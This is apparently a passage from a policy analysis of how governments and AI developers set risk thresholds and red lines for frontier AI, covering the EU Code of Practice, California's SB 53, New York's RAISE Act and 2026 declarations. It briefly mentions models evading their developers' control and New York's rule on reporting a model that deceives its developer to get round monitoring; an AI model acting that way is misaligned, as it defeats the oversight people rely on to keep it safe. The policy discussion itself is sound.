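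Campaigners do not regard this as a reason to wait. The post argues that the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs, not on what developers can manage, and that nuclear operators have to prove the probability of failure is extraordinarily low before they open a plant. This is a convincing case for putting the burden of proof on developers. The post also concedes that "never" means "with a very low probability" in practice, and someone has to decide how low, as HSE did for nuclear power. A strict "never" would ban every large language model on the market, which few governments are likely to accept.

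Some red lines can be guaranteed. A government can keep AI out of nuclear launches by building a launch system that no model is connected to. In this respect, red lines on what institutions do with AI are better candidates for an absolute ban than red lines on how a model behaves. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* cites work by Touzet and colleagues that recommends a similar mixture, with firm guarantees against categorically unacceptable events and probability estimates for other risks. But even a rule that a human must decide can be hard to check because, as participants in the London round table pointed out, the human may simply approve whatever the system recommends.

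The campaign wants an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to verify compliance with the red lines. It cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. An AI model would be harder to inspect than a chemical stockpile, because its weights fit on a few disks and inspectors would have to discover its abilities through tests that it may recognise. The campaign also cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining it.

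### Lines already crossed

AI systems may already have crossed some of these red lines. In Beijing, the scientists said no system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. On a natural reading, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra crossed that line when it reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity.

The campaign's equivalent forbids only the "uncontrolled release" of such systems, and OpenAI could reply that its safeguards control the release. That wording is easier for companies to accept, but it raises the same question as the Seoul commitments about how good the safeguards must be.

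Self-improvement raises the same problem. Participants in the London round table noted that companies already use AI to train and improve other AI systems, so any limit now would be arbitrary. Companies could still obey an arbitrary limit, as drivers can obey speed limits, but it is harder to defend as an absolute moral prohibition. That may be why the organisers now describe their proposal for self-improvement as a threshold.

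The organisers treat the lines that companies have already crossed as a reason to act quickly. The Future Society suggests that regulators start by holding companies to the limits in their own frameworks, and reports that many participants thought red lines could become purely symbolic without technical verification. The campaign also notes that states negotiated the nuclear and biological weapons treaties during the Cold War, and that smaller countries agreed to ban landmines without the largest military powers.

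The landmine ban is a less encouraging precedent for frontier AI, because the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, did not join it. A coalition without them would need leverage over foreign companies. The Beijing scientists proposed getting it by making access to global markets depend on an audit of each country's rules. But a company can give up that access, and participants in London warned that AI providers might avoid regions with strict red lines.

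## What governments have specified since Seoul

Governments have never agreed on the thresholds that their ministers planned in Seoul. The European Union, California and New York have since written their own rules, which settle some questions that the companies' commitments left open. All three name dangers that a developer must consider, and the two American laws also define how large a harm must be to count. None specifies how likely a harm may be before a developer has to stop.

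### What became of the ministers' pledge

In May 2024, ministers from 27 nations and the EU planned to identify thresholds for AI risk and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Computer Weekly overstated this pledge when it reported that they were "to set red lines on AI risk".

The work that followed was mostly consultation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, invited public comments on risk thresholds in the summer of 2024 and then took part in the survey of 166 experts. The UK's AI Safety Institute held its conference on companies' frameworks that November. The final version of the international scientific report, published in January 2025, was meant to summarise the evidence and recommended no policies. Governments therefore had plenty of material on how to set a threshold, but they do not appear to have published a joint proposal for one.

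The Paris summit ended on 11 February 2025 with a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, which about 60 countries signed. It dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and international cooperation. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but they set no threshold, listed no dangerous capabilities and gave no new date for doing either.

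The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The British government, which had co-chaired the session that produced the pledge, complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The US administration that had signed the Seoul statement had left office three weeks earlier. In his Paris speech, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation.

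The United States rejoined the signatories at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It and China were among 86 countries that signed a joint statement on "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI, but the statement contained no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*.

### The European Code of Practice

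The EU also signed the ministers' statement, and its rules come closest to what the ministers had planned. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. These are roughly those that arise from a model's advanced abilities and could spread widely enough to damage public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act defines a risk as a combination of probability and severity, but gives no figure for either.

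The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet these duties. Independent experts wrote it for the European Commission's AI Office, with comments from about a thousand participants. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed the whole Code that summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

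The safety chapter replaces the Seoul promise about thresholds with a procedure:

1. The provider considers four dangers that the Code names: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also looks for others.
2. For each of the four, it defines tiers of risk. The tiers must be measurable, must refer to what a model can do, and must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The provider may add estimates of risk.
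3. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justifies that method. It leaves a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected.
4. It goes ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model.

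The provider sends its framework, and a report on each model, to the AI Office.

Several of these steps repair weaknesses in the Seoul text. A signatory with a model in this class could not leave out loss of control, which Meta's framework omits. It must judge the overall risk as well as each of the four dangers separately. It must also justify its decision to a regulator with the power to ask questions, whereas under the Seoul commitments an explanation can be a sentence about a board vote.

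The Code still leaves the provider to decide how much risk is acceptable. It contains no probability and no number of deaths, so one signatory could accept a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that its model helps to start a deadly epidemic, and another could refuse anything above 1 in a million. The provider does not have to choose a probability at all, since tiers based only on capabilities are enough.

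The Commission can disagree with the provider. Under the Act it may evaluate a model itself, ask the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, and have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act scheduled these powers to start in August 2026, a year after the provider's duties began.

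The EU has therefore reserved the final decision on what is unacceptable but has not announced how it would decide. Britain's HSE could also find a risk intolerable without calculating it, but it had published the limits it normally applied and its reasons for them, so a factory owner could predict most of its decisions. AI providers have much less information for predicting the AI Office's decisions.

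### California's 50 people and a billion dollars

California was the first American state to set a numerical threshold for catastrophic harm from frontier models. It did so in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026.

The law has three thresholds, two of which determine whom it covers. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million (MultiState, 2025). These two thresholds measure the size of a training run and of a business, and have little to do with how much risk is tolerable. A start-up below the revenue threshold would not have to publish a safety framework, even if its model were very dangerous.

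The third threshold, in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), specifies the harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

According to Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*, the harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. The fraud that takes £5 billion a year from pensioners would probably fall outside the law, because it consists of many thousands of separate thefts.

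The law also fixes a baseline, which company frameworks often allow to shift. Information from a model does not count if people can find it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot argue that its model adds no risk because a rival's model already gives the same advice. Under this rule, the tenth company in the earlier example would not have been able to count the help from the first nine companies' models as part of the baseline.

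An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and would also have required outside audits from 2030. The final law lowered the number to 50 and dropped the audits. It requires the state's technology department to report each year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether the definitions need updating, so the figure could change again.

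#### What the developer still decides

The definition addresses likelihood only through the words "foreseeable and material". Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping somebody kill 60 people. One lawyer could call that risk immaterial because it is half of what HSE tolerates from a chemical plant. Another could reply that no developer would describe a possible mass killing as immaterial to its business. Only a court or a regulator could settle the argument, and the statute gives no numerical threshold.

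A large developer must publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model "could pose" a catastrophic risk, and how it applies mitigations. The law does not set those thresholds or specify how good the mitigations must be. It requires the company to review its assessments when deciding whether to release a model, but does not forbid releasing one that fails them.

According to the California Legislature's analysis, the bill also requires a large developer to publish a report on its risk assessments when it releases a new model, including whether the model reached any of the company's thresholds. This closes a gap in the Seoul text, under which a company could announce its thresholds and not disclose that a model had crossed one.

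The law's greatest effect may come from making developers' published promises enforceable. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company writes that it will halt development at a certain level and then continues, the state's attorney general can sue it.

Under this law, a court could enforce OpenAI's undertaking to "halt further development" at its Critical thresholds, but it would have almost nothing to enforce in xAI's statement that it "may" shut a system down. Firmer promises therefore carry more legal risk, which gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A company can also amend its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest of the large developers.

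### New York's amended law

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. "Unreasonable" is vague, but the state would have set this limit, and courts have long experience deciding what is reasonable.

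Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment brought the law much closer to California's and removed the ban on deployment. It also left out third-party audits and whistleblower protections and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

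New York will require large developers to publish frameworks explaining how they set their own "catastrophic risk" thresholds, as California does (Davis Polk's *New York joins California* compares the two laws). New York requires them to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours.

One of the events developers must report is close to a red line on behaviour. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A single case is enough, so nobody has to decide what rate of deception is tolerable. The law requires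 the developer to report the deception but not to switch off the model.

New York also gives rule-making power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office could eventually require more detail than the statute does. California has no comparable body, and its definitions can change only through new legislation.

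| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | No figure; the AI Act describes systemic risk in words | State: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | State: as in California |
| Likelihood | Developer, which must justify its method to the AI Office | Developer; the state asks only whether a risk is "foreseeable and material" | Developer; as in California |
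| Domains | The Code names four dangers; the developer looks for more | State: weapons, unsupervised attacks and crimes, loss of control | State: as in California |
| Response | The Code forbids going ahead with an unacceptable risk; the developer judges whether it is one, and the Commission can overrule it | Developer, which must then follow its own framework | Developer; as in California |

In California, Highbar, the imaginary company that would tolerate anything up to an even chance of killing a billion people, could no longer define a catastrophe as a billion deaths. The state counts anything above 50 casualties, a threshold 20 million times lower. Highbar could still publish a policy of accepting up to an even chance of 50 deaths, and follow it faithfully. Its lawyers would worry about the word "material", but the law sets no lower limit on probability that Highbar would have breached.

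Under the European Code, Highbar would have to justify that even chance to the AI Office and would almost certainly fail. A company whose risk tolerance was ten times too high might succeed, because the Office has published no figure to compare it with.

### The American framework that nobody can read

The US federal government may already have a threshold for frontier models, but it has not published one. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that in June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to "covered frontier models" 30 days before release. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline, and on 4 August the White House presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and the companies agreed to it. *‘Baffling’: White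 House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the best account of the framework's contents, citing people familiar with the briefing. It reportedly covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. One of these people said that the framework does not clearly define either of the last two conditions. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and the June order allows the tests behind that decision to be classified.

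The framework reportedly sets a threshold for reviewing a model. It is not known whether it also sets a level of risk at which the government would ask a company not to release one. Developers take part voluntarily, but critics doubt that they are free to refuse. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement the functional equivalent of a licensing regime, in which the president sets the standards and the timing of releases without authority from Congress.

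The reasons for keeping some tests secret don't apply to the level of risk a government will tolerate. A published test for cyberattack skills could show adversaries what to look for, and developers might train their models to pass it. But a terrorist would learn nothing useful from a statement that the government will accept a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack.

The framework also appears to leave out models with published weights, although publishing a model's weights usually makes it more dangerous. In the earlier example, publishing the weights made an attack 100 times as likely, so a review that skipped that release would examine only the safer one.

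The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would give oversight of frontier models to a civilian-led federal body. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told Fortune that AI governance should happen where people can see and question it.

### Declarations in the autumn of 2026

Governments issued several statements in quick succession after a summer in which AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests. None of the statements specifies what level of risk is intolerable.

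| Date | Initiative | Who agreed to it or asked for it | Nearest thing to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission on the first list | A body that could convene states when models cross capability thresholds, which the call does not name |
| 29 September | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | President Trump and six companies | Controls that must operate "as intended" |
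| 9 November | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Six countries, ten companies and four civil society signatories | Safety standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| 23 November | Request for a global framework within a year | The UN Secretary-General | None |

#### A body to convene states

The September call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), comes closest to the old Seoul idea. In its third point, the signatories ask UN members to consider creating a global body that could set standards, help verify compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The signatories, who include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, also want companies to test every model before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.

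If states had adopted OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, such an institution could have convened governments to discuss OpenAI's Astra in the 27 days between the company's first warning and the model's release. But it would first have needed OpenAI's test results, a way to check them, and some idea of what those governments could do about a model in another country. The call does not specify any of this, or the thresholds themselves.

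*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, the most important home government for frontier AI developers, among the countries that had not signed the call by 22 September, along with China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India.

The next day, company leaders addressed the UN Security Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Common measurements would make companies' thresholds comparable, which they are not now, but would not settle where the limit should be.

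#### Four layers of control

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, signed a two-page accord with Trump at the White House. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for each company to have internal controls over a model's abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors that receives the reports.

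This goes further on oversight than Seoul, where a company only has to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all". But the auditor assesses whether the controls work as intended, and the company decides what the controls are meant to do. An auditor could confirm that Highbar's panel met every year, estimated the risk correctly and found it below 50 per cent, but would have no grounds to object to the 50 per cent limit itself, because the accord contains no thresholds and no promise to stop.

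Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn its measures into law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the measures to reporters as a start.

#### The Paris Call and the UN's deadline

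The Paris Call is the only one of these texts presented as a continuation of Seoul. Its signatories, who include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, cite the Frontier AI Safety Commitments as part of its groundwork. They agree to build a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, particularly cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare companies' tests.

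In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the companies also commit to comply with safety standards set or recognised by the competent national authorities, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. If a national authority adopted a numerical limit, these companies would already have promised to keep to it. At present the promise covers rules such as the EU's and California's, which leave the question of likelihood to the developer.

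The French and Canadian versions of the text differ. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the areas where the signatories want immediate results, while the Canadian version mentions only transparency, incident reporting and risk management.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a "globally inclusive" framework for managing AI risks, with international oversight to keep the technology under human control, Euronews reports. He did not propose a risk threshold. The UN held its first meeting of all members dedicated to AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

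A framework that met his deadline would arrive in November 2027, three and a half years after the ministers in Seoul announced their plan. The British government, which co-hosted that summit, may try to move sooner. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during the UK's coming presidency of the G20.

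## Whether governments should have set the thresholds

In May 2024, governments could have written into the text that companies signed in Seoul how much risk from frontier AI is too much. By February 2025, they could have published the threshold proposals that ministers hoped to bring to Paris. They can still set a threshold now, by law or by treaty.

The case for a public limit has changed little since Seoul, but the case against one has weakened. Governments had good reasons to leave a shared number out of the Seoul text. They had weaker reasons for bringing no proposal to Paris, and they now have few for letting companies decide what probability of disaster is acceptable.

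Hardly anyone defends letting companies set the thresholds permanently. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, experts strongly rejected leaving thresholds to companies alone. They also rejected having companies set them for now and governments take over eventually (−1.03 on a scale from −2 to 2), an arrangement close to what happened after Seoul.

### The case for a public limit

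The argument that governments should have set the thresholds has four premises: how much risk to impose on other people is a value judgement, such judgements belong to bodies that answer to the people at risk, developers have a commercial interest in a lenient limit, and states already set limits in other dangerous industries.

Suppose two companies agree that a model has a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of helping somebody kill 50 people, but only one releases it. More testing would not settle their disagreement, which is about whether the risk is worth taking. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that specialists at the Paris summit, including some from the nuclear and aviation industries, acknowledged that thresholds are "laden with value judgements", which a precise probability can conceal.

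A company whose worst accident is an epidemic has a much weaker claim to decide alone how much risk is acceptable than a business that imposes only small risks on strangers. A delivery firm, for example, can operate without a government threshold for how many pedestrians its vans may kill, and never has to declare one itself. But it must follow speed limits that others set, and its worst accident would kill a handful of people.

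#### Who answers to the people at risk

Several groups conclude that the judgement belongs to the public. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute call for democratic deliberation about how much harm to human life is acceptable. They argue that AI companies and organisations focused on "AI safety" have taken over these decisions. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), from SaferAI, defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI, and makes regulators responsible for setting it through "democratically legitimate processes". Koessler and colleagues also regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds.

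This premise is weaker than it looks, because a government answers only to its own citizens, and some governments barely do that. An American limit would bind the companies whose models might harm Kenyans, but Kenyans could not vote on it. A government that wants a powerful model for its own military also has a reason to set a lenient limit. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that talk of an arms race is lowering safety standards so that armed forces can adopt AI faster.

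Events since 2024 strengthen this objection. The White House presented its framework for frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it. Citizens cannot hold a government to a limit they have never seen, and in that respect a company that publishes its framework is more open than the government overseeing it. The premise therefore supports a limit that a government sets in public after a debate, but gives little support to one that officials and companies agree on in private.

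#### The commercial interest

Experts worry about the developers' stake in the outcome. In the OECD survey, the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set drew the second-highest agreement of 98 statements (1.54).

Developers have a reason beyond ordinary greed to take too much risk, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing an epidemic that kills a million people. At HSE's 2001 valuation of about £1 million for each death prevented, the epidemic would be a £1 trillion loss, so the expected harm is £10 billion. The epidemic would bankrupt a developer worth £100 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only £1 billion. If it expects to earn £2 billion from releasing the model, the release is profitable, although the expected harm to everyone else is five times those earnings.

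Companies don't always act on this incentive. OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026 when it could not rule out that a model had reached its highest cyber threshold, and it lost time against its rivals as a result. But other companies have changed their limits in ways that fit the incentive. xAI removed its draft capability thresholds after a model exceeded them, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not.

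Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, object to concentrating decisions in one company, even when that company behaves well. In the spring of 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early warning level for cyberattacks and that it was speeding up its mitigations. The Berkeley researchers welcomed the disclosure but found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to define the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next.

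#### What other industries show

Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compare nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They find that in all four, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk, producers have to show that their products meet the standard, and inspectors check that they do.

The comparison supports state limits, though it does not prove that AI should have had one in 2024. Behrens and Özcan picked industries with well-developed safety systems, so it is not surprising that they found regulators there. They also observe that limits often came surprisingly late, after an accident that drew public attention. The United States passed its first safety law for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. The absence of a state limit in Seoul fits this pattern, which Behrens and Özcan consider a mistake that governments should stop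 repeating.

### What Uuk and colleagues asked their experts

The survey that campaigners for externally set limits cite most prominently is narrower than they sometimes suggest. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues invited 303 specialists in August 2024 to rate 27 safety measures. Seventy-six completed the questionnaire, and another 29 started but did not finish it. The respondents worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

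For each measure, they rated how strongly they agreed that it would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons and other serious threats to public health, and harmful discrimination. The researchers told them to assume that the law required the measure, the company carried it out well and a competent regulator supervised it.

One measure was "intolerable risk thresholds". A third party, such as a regulator or a standards body, would set red lines for risk or capability, and companies would prepare to halt development and deployment immediately if a model crossed one.

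| Measure | Share who agreed it would reduce risk, lowest to highest of the four areas | Share who did not rate it infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | 98% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% | 99% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% | 98% |
| Third-party thresholds with an immediate halt | 51–78% | 97% |

Between about 39 and 59 of the 76 experts therefore thought that such thresholds would help, depending on the danger. Uuk and colleagues did not ask who should set them. The measure they described included a third party, so an expert who agreed may have liked the threshold, the halt, the outside body, or all of them. Raman and colleagues overstate this result when they say that 51 to 78 per cent of experts agreed on the need for third parties to set thresholds. Uuk and colleagues warn that experts who agreed that a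 measure would work did not necessarily support adopting it, since the survey did not ask them to weigh its costs.

The 97 per cent includes everyone except the two or so people who ticked "not feasible", an option for measures that science or technology could not yet support. It does not show that 97 per cent expected a halt to happen. Several respondents doubted that companies facing competition would stop when they reached a threshold, and at least one feared that thresholds would turn into a box-ticking exercise. Many thought it hard to define a threshold for something as diffuse as bias or damage to democracy.

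The sample probably leaned towards caution, as the researchers acknowledge. People from industry made up 17 per cent of those invited and 8 per cent (about six people) of those who finished. Four in ten respondents came from universities and almost as many from non-profits.

The findings are still useful. Most of the specialists, a group inclined to worry about AI, thought that limits set by outside parties would reduce every kind of risk they considered, and almost none thought the technical obstacles were insurmountable. The results were published on 14 November 2024, too late to inform the Seoul commitments but three months before the Paris summit.

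### The case for leaving the level open

#### The state of the science

A month after the Seoul summit, Koessler and colleagues judged estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine whether a company may release a model. Participants in the OECD's Paris session saw the same problem.

This is a good objection to relying on an estimate, but a government can decide how much risk to tolerate without one. The people living below a dam can decide that a 1 in 5,000 chance that it will drown 2,000 of them is too high before any engineer has inspected the wall. Some participants in Paris made a similar argument, pointing out that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss its thresholds. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that aviation, medicines and nuclear power all set standards before their safety science was mature,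 and that the pressure to meet those standards produced the science.

That history seems to conflict with Behrens and Özcan's finding that limits came late, but both can be true, because a regulator may act years after the first accident and still be ahead of the researchers.

Governments could have set part of the threshold without new science, as California has since shown by defining the size of a catastrophe in law. Nothing researchers learned between the Paris summit in February 2025 and the law's passage in September made its threshold of 50 casualties a better choice. The ministers had planned to identify when risks become severe, and agreeing on a size of harm would have been a respectable start.

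The scientific objection is strongest against a rule that automatically halts a release when a risk estimate exceeds a threshold. The objection to such a rule is still strong, because estimates for biological weapons still rest largely on expert judgement. But it is a poor reason for governments to keep putting off choosing the threshold. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed setting acceptance criteria as an open problem, so a government that waits for researchers to settle the matter cannot know how long it will wait.

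#### Keeping rivals at the table

Some companies might not have signed the Seoul commitments if they had included a shared numerical threshold. According to Singer, the creators of the commitments wanted Chinese companies to join, and a company in Beijing or Abu Dhabi would have had to accept a level of risk chosen mostly by foreign governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists among the advantages of voluntary measures that they let a company use one approach across countries with different legal and political systems.

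Nobody can test whether thresholds set by governments would have kept companies from signing. The Paris summit suggests that the worry was reasonable, since the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a statement that contained no threshold. But the signatures that the open wording secured have turned out to mean less than they seemed to. By December 2025, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had published no framework. If a numerical threshold had kept only those eight away, the public would have lost very little, but losing OpenAI or Google would have been serious.

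Governments could also have asked every company to publish the size and likelihood of the harm it would tolerate, and let each choose its own figures. This would have been easier and required no agreement between rivals. The Seoul footnote lists an estimate of risk as one of several ways to define a threshold, and companies chose others. If the text had required an estimate, a company could still have picked a terrible number, as the imaginary Highbar does, but people could have seen it and compared it with a competitor's. SaferAI's framework recommends much the same until regulators act. It asks developers to state their tolerance, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

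The most reasonable criticism of what governments did in May 2024 is that they could have asked each company to disclose its own threshold. They were probably right not to insist on one threshold for every company.

#### A bad official line

An official limit can be worse than none if it is too lenient, because a company can use it to avoid blame. Suppose the governments in Paris had adopted the 25-point threshold that Raman and colleagues proposed that same month. A company whose model added 24 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success would have been within the limit, even though the model could have added over 100 times the risk that HSE tolerates from a chemical plant. After an attack, the company could have told a court that it had met the international standard.

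The Berkeley researchers meant their threshold to be cautious, so there is a real danger of setting one wrongly by accident. But delay is also dangerous, because a government that sets a limit once the products are on sale will be tempted to choose one that they already meet, as British ministers did at Canvey Island. If a government adopted HSE's figure for AI today, and the forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics are even roughly right, it might have to order companies to withdraw models that millions of people use. A limit announced in early 2025 would have met less resistance.

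Lawmakers can make it harder for companies to use a government limit to deflect blame by treating the limit as a minimum standard, as HSE does when it requires operators to keep reducing risks that are already tolerable. They can also specify that meeting the limit is no defence against negligence. A company that sets its own limit can already deflect blame by telling the public that it has kept to its framework.

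#### Room for experiment

Gillian Hadfield praised the flexibility of the Seoul text when companies signed it. Wang and colleagues describe flexibility as a general benefit of voluntary measures, because it lets companies try different ways of meeting a commitment and pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk.

Companies did experiment, and the SaferAI graders found good ideas scattered among their frameworks. But no company published a likelihood of harm, so governments had no range of risk levels to learn from. The argument for letting companies experiment is therefore much weaker when it comes to setting the level of risk.

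The White House's earlier commitments had given some reason to doubt that companies would keep voluntary promises. From July 2023, sixteen companies promised measures such as testing their models for dangers and protecting their weights. Wang and colleagues scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no questions about these promises, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 52 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Eleven of the sixteen had no public evidence of keeping their promise to protect weights.

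Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security. But Wang and colleagues found that the wording of the White House commitments was often too vague to show what would count as keeping a promise, and nobody was responsible for monitoring compliance. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be sufficient and require a public report, for example after six months. The Seoul text improved on the White House's by giving companies a date for publishing a framework, but it did not specify what would make a threshold sufficient.

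### Sharing the decision between state and developer

A middle position gives each side the part it is better placed to handle. The state decides how likely a harm of a given size may be. The developer works out what its model must not be able to do, and proves that it stays within the limit. Raman and colleagues propose this, the SaferAI framework describes most of the machinery, and the LessWrong post wants it for the ten or twelve largest developers, roughly those that spend at least $10 billion a year on AI research. In practice it might work like this:

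1. A regulator announces that no developer may add more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 50 people or more.
2. The developer estimates that somebody attempts such an attack once a decade, and that its filters stop nine attackers in ten. It may then raise the chance of success of those who get through by at most 2 percentage points.
3. It turns this into two targets that it can test: a result on dangerous tasks that the model must stay below, and a success rate that the filters must stay above. The SaferAI framework calls these key risk indicators and key control indicators.
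4. It submits a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risk is below the limit, and the regulator accepts or rejects it.

This arrangement answers several objections. The state does not have to guess which test will still be useful in two years, the value judgement is public, and the technical work stays with the people who know the model. The LessWrong post proposes that regulators assess the product as customers receive it, including the tools around the model, so a developer that published its weights could not count filters that anyone can remove as safeguards.

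The second step is the weak point, because the permitted gain depends on how many attempts the developer assumes. A model that added 10 points would exceed the limit fivefold at one attempt a decade but use only half of it at one a century. A company could therefore pass by assuming that terrorists will rarely make an attempt, and it knows much less about terrorists than an intelligence agency does. The state would have to supply the expected number of attempts as well, or at least approve it.

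The state also has to set a limit for the whole industry, or total risk will grow with every new company. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls for public discussion before anyone accepts judging a model against its rivals as good practice. The SaferAI framework defines risk tolerance as a total, which seems to require dividing that total among developers, but it doesn't say how.

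Experts have been lukewarm about similar ideas. In the OECD survey, a statement that governments should set the outer bounds and companies the individual thresholds scored −0.03, almost exactly neutral. The statement did not mention proof, so it is not quite the same as this proposal. Respondents to a survey by Uuk and colleagues did consider proof, and rated the sharing of safety cases relatively low for effectiveness. Some feared that companies would withhold the important parts as trade secrets, or that the documents would become routine paperwork. Raman and colleagues recognise that regulators would need many more skilled staff to judge safety cases.

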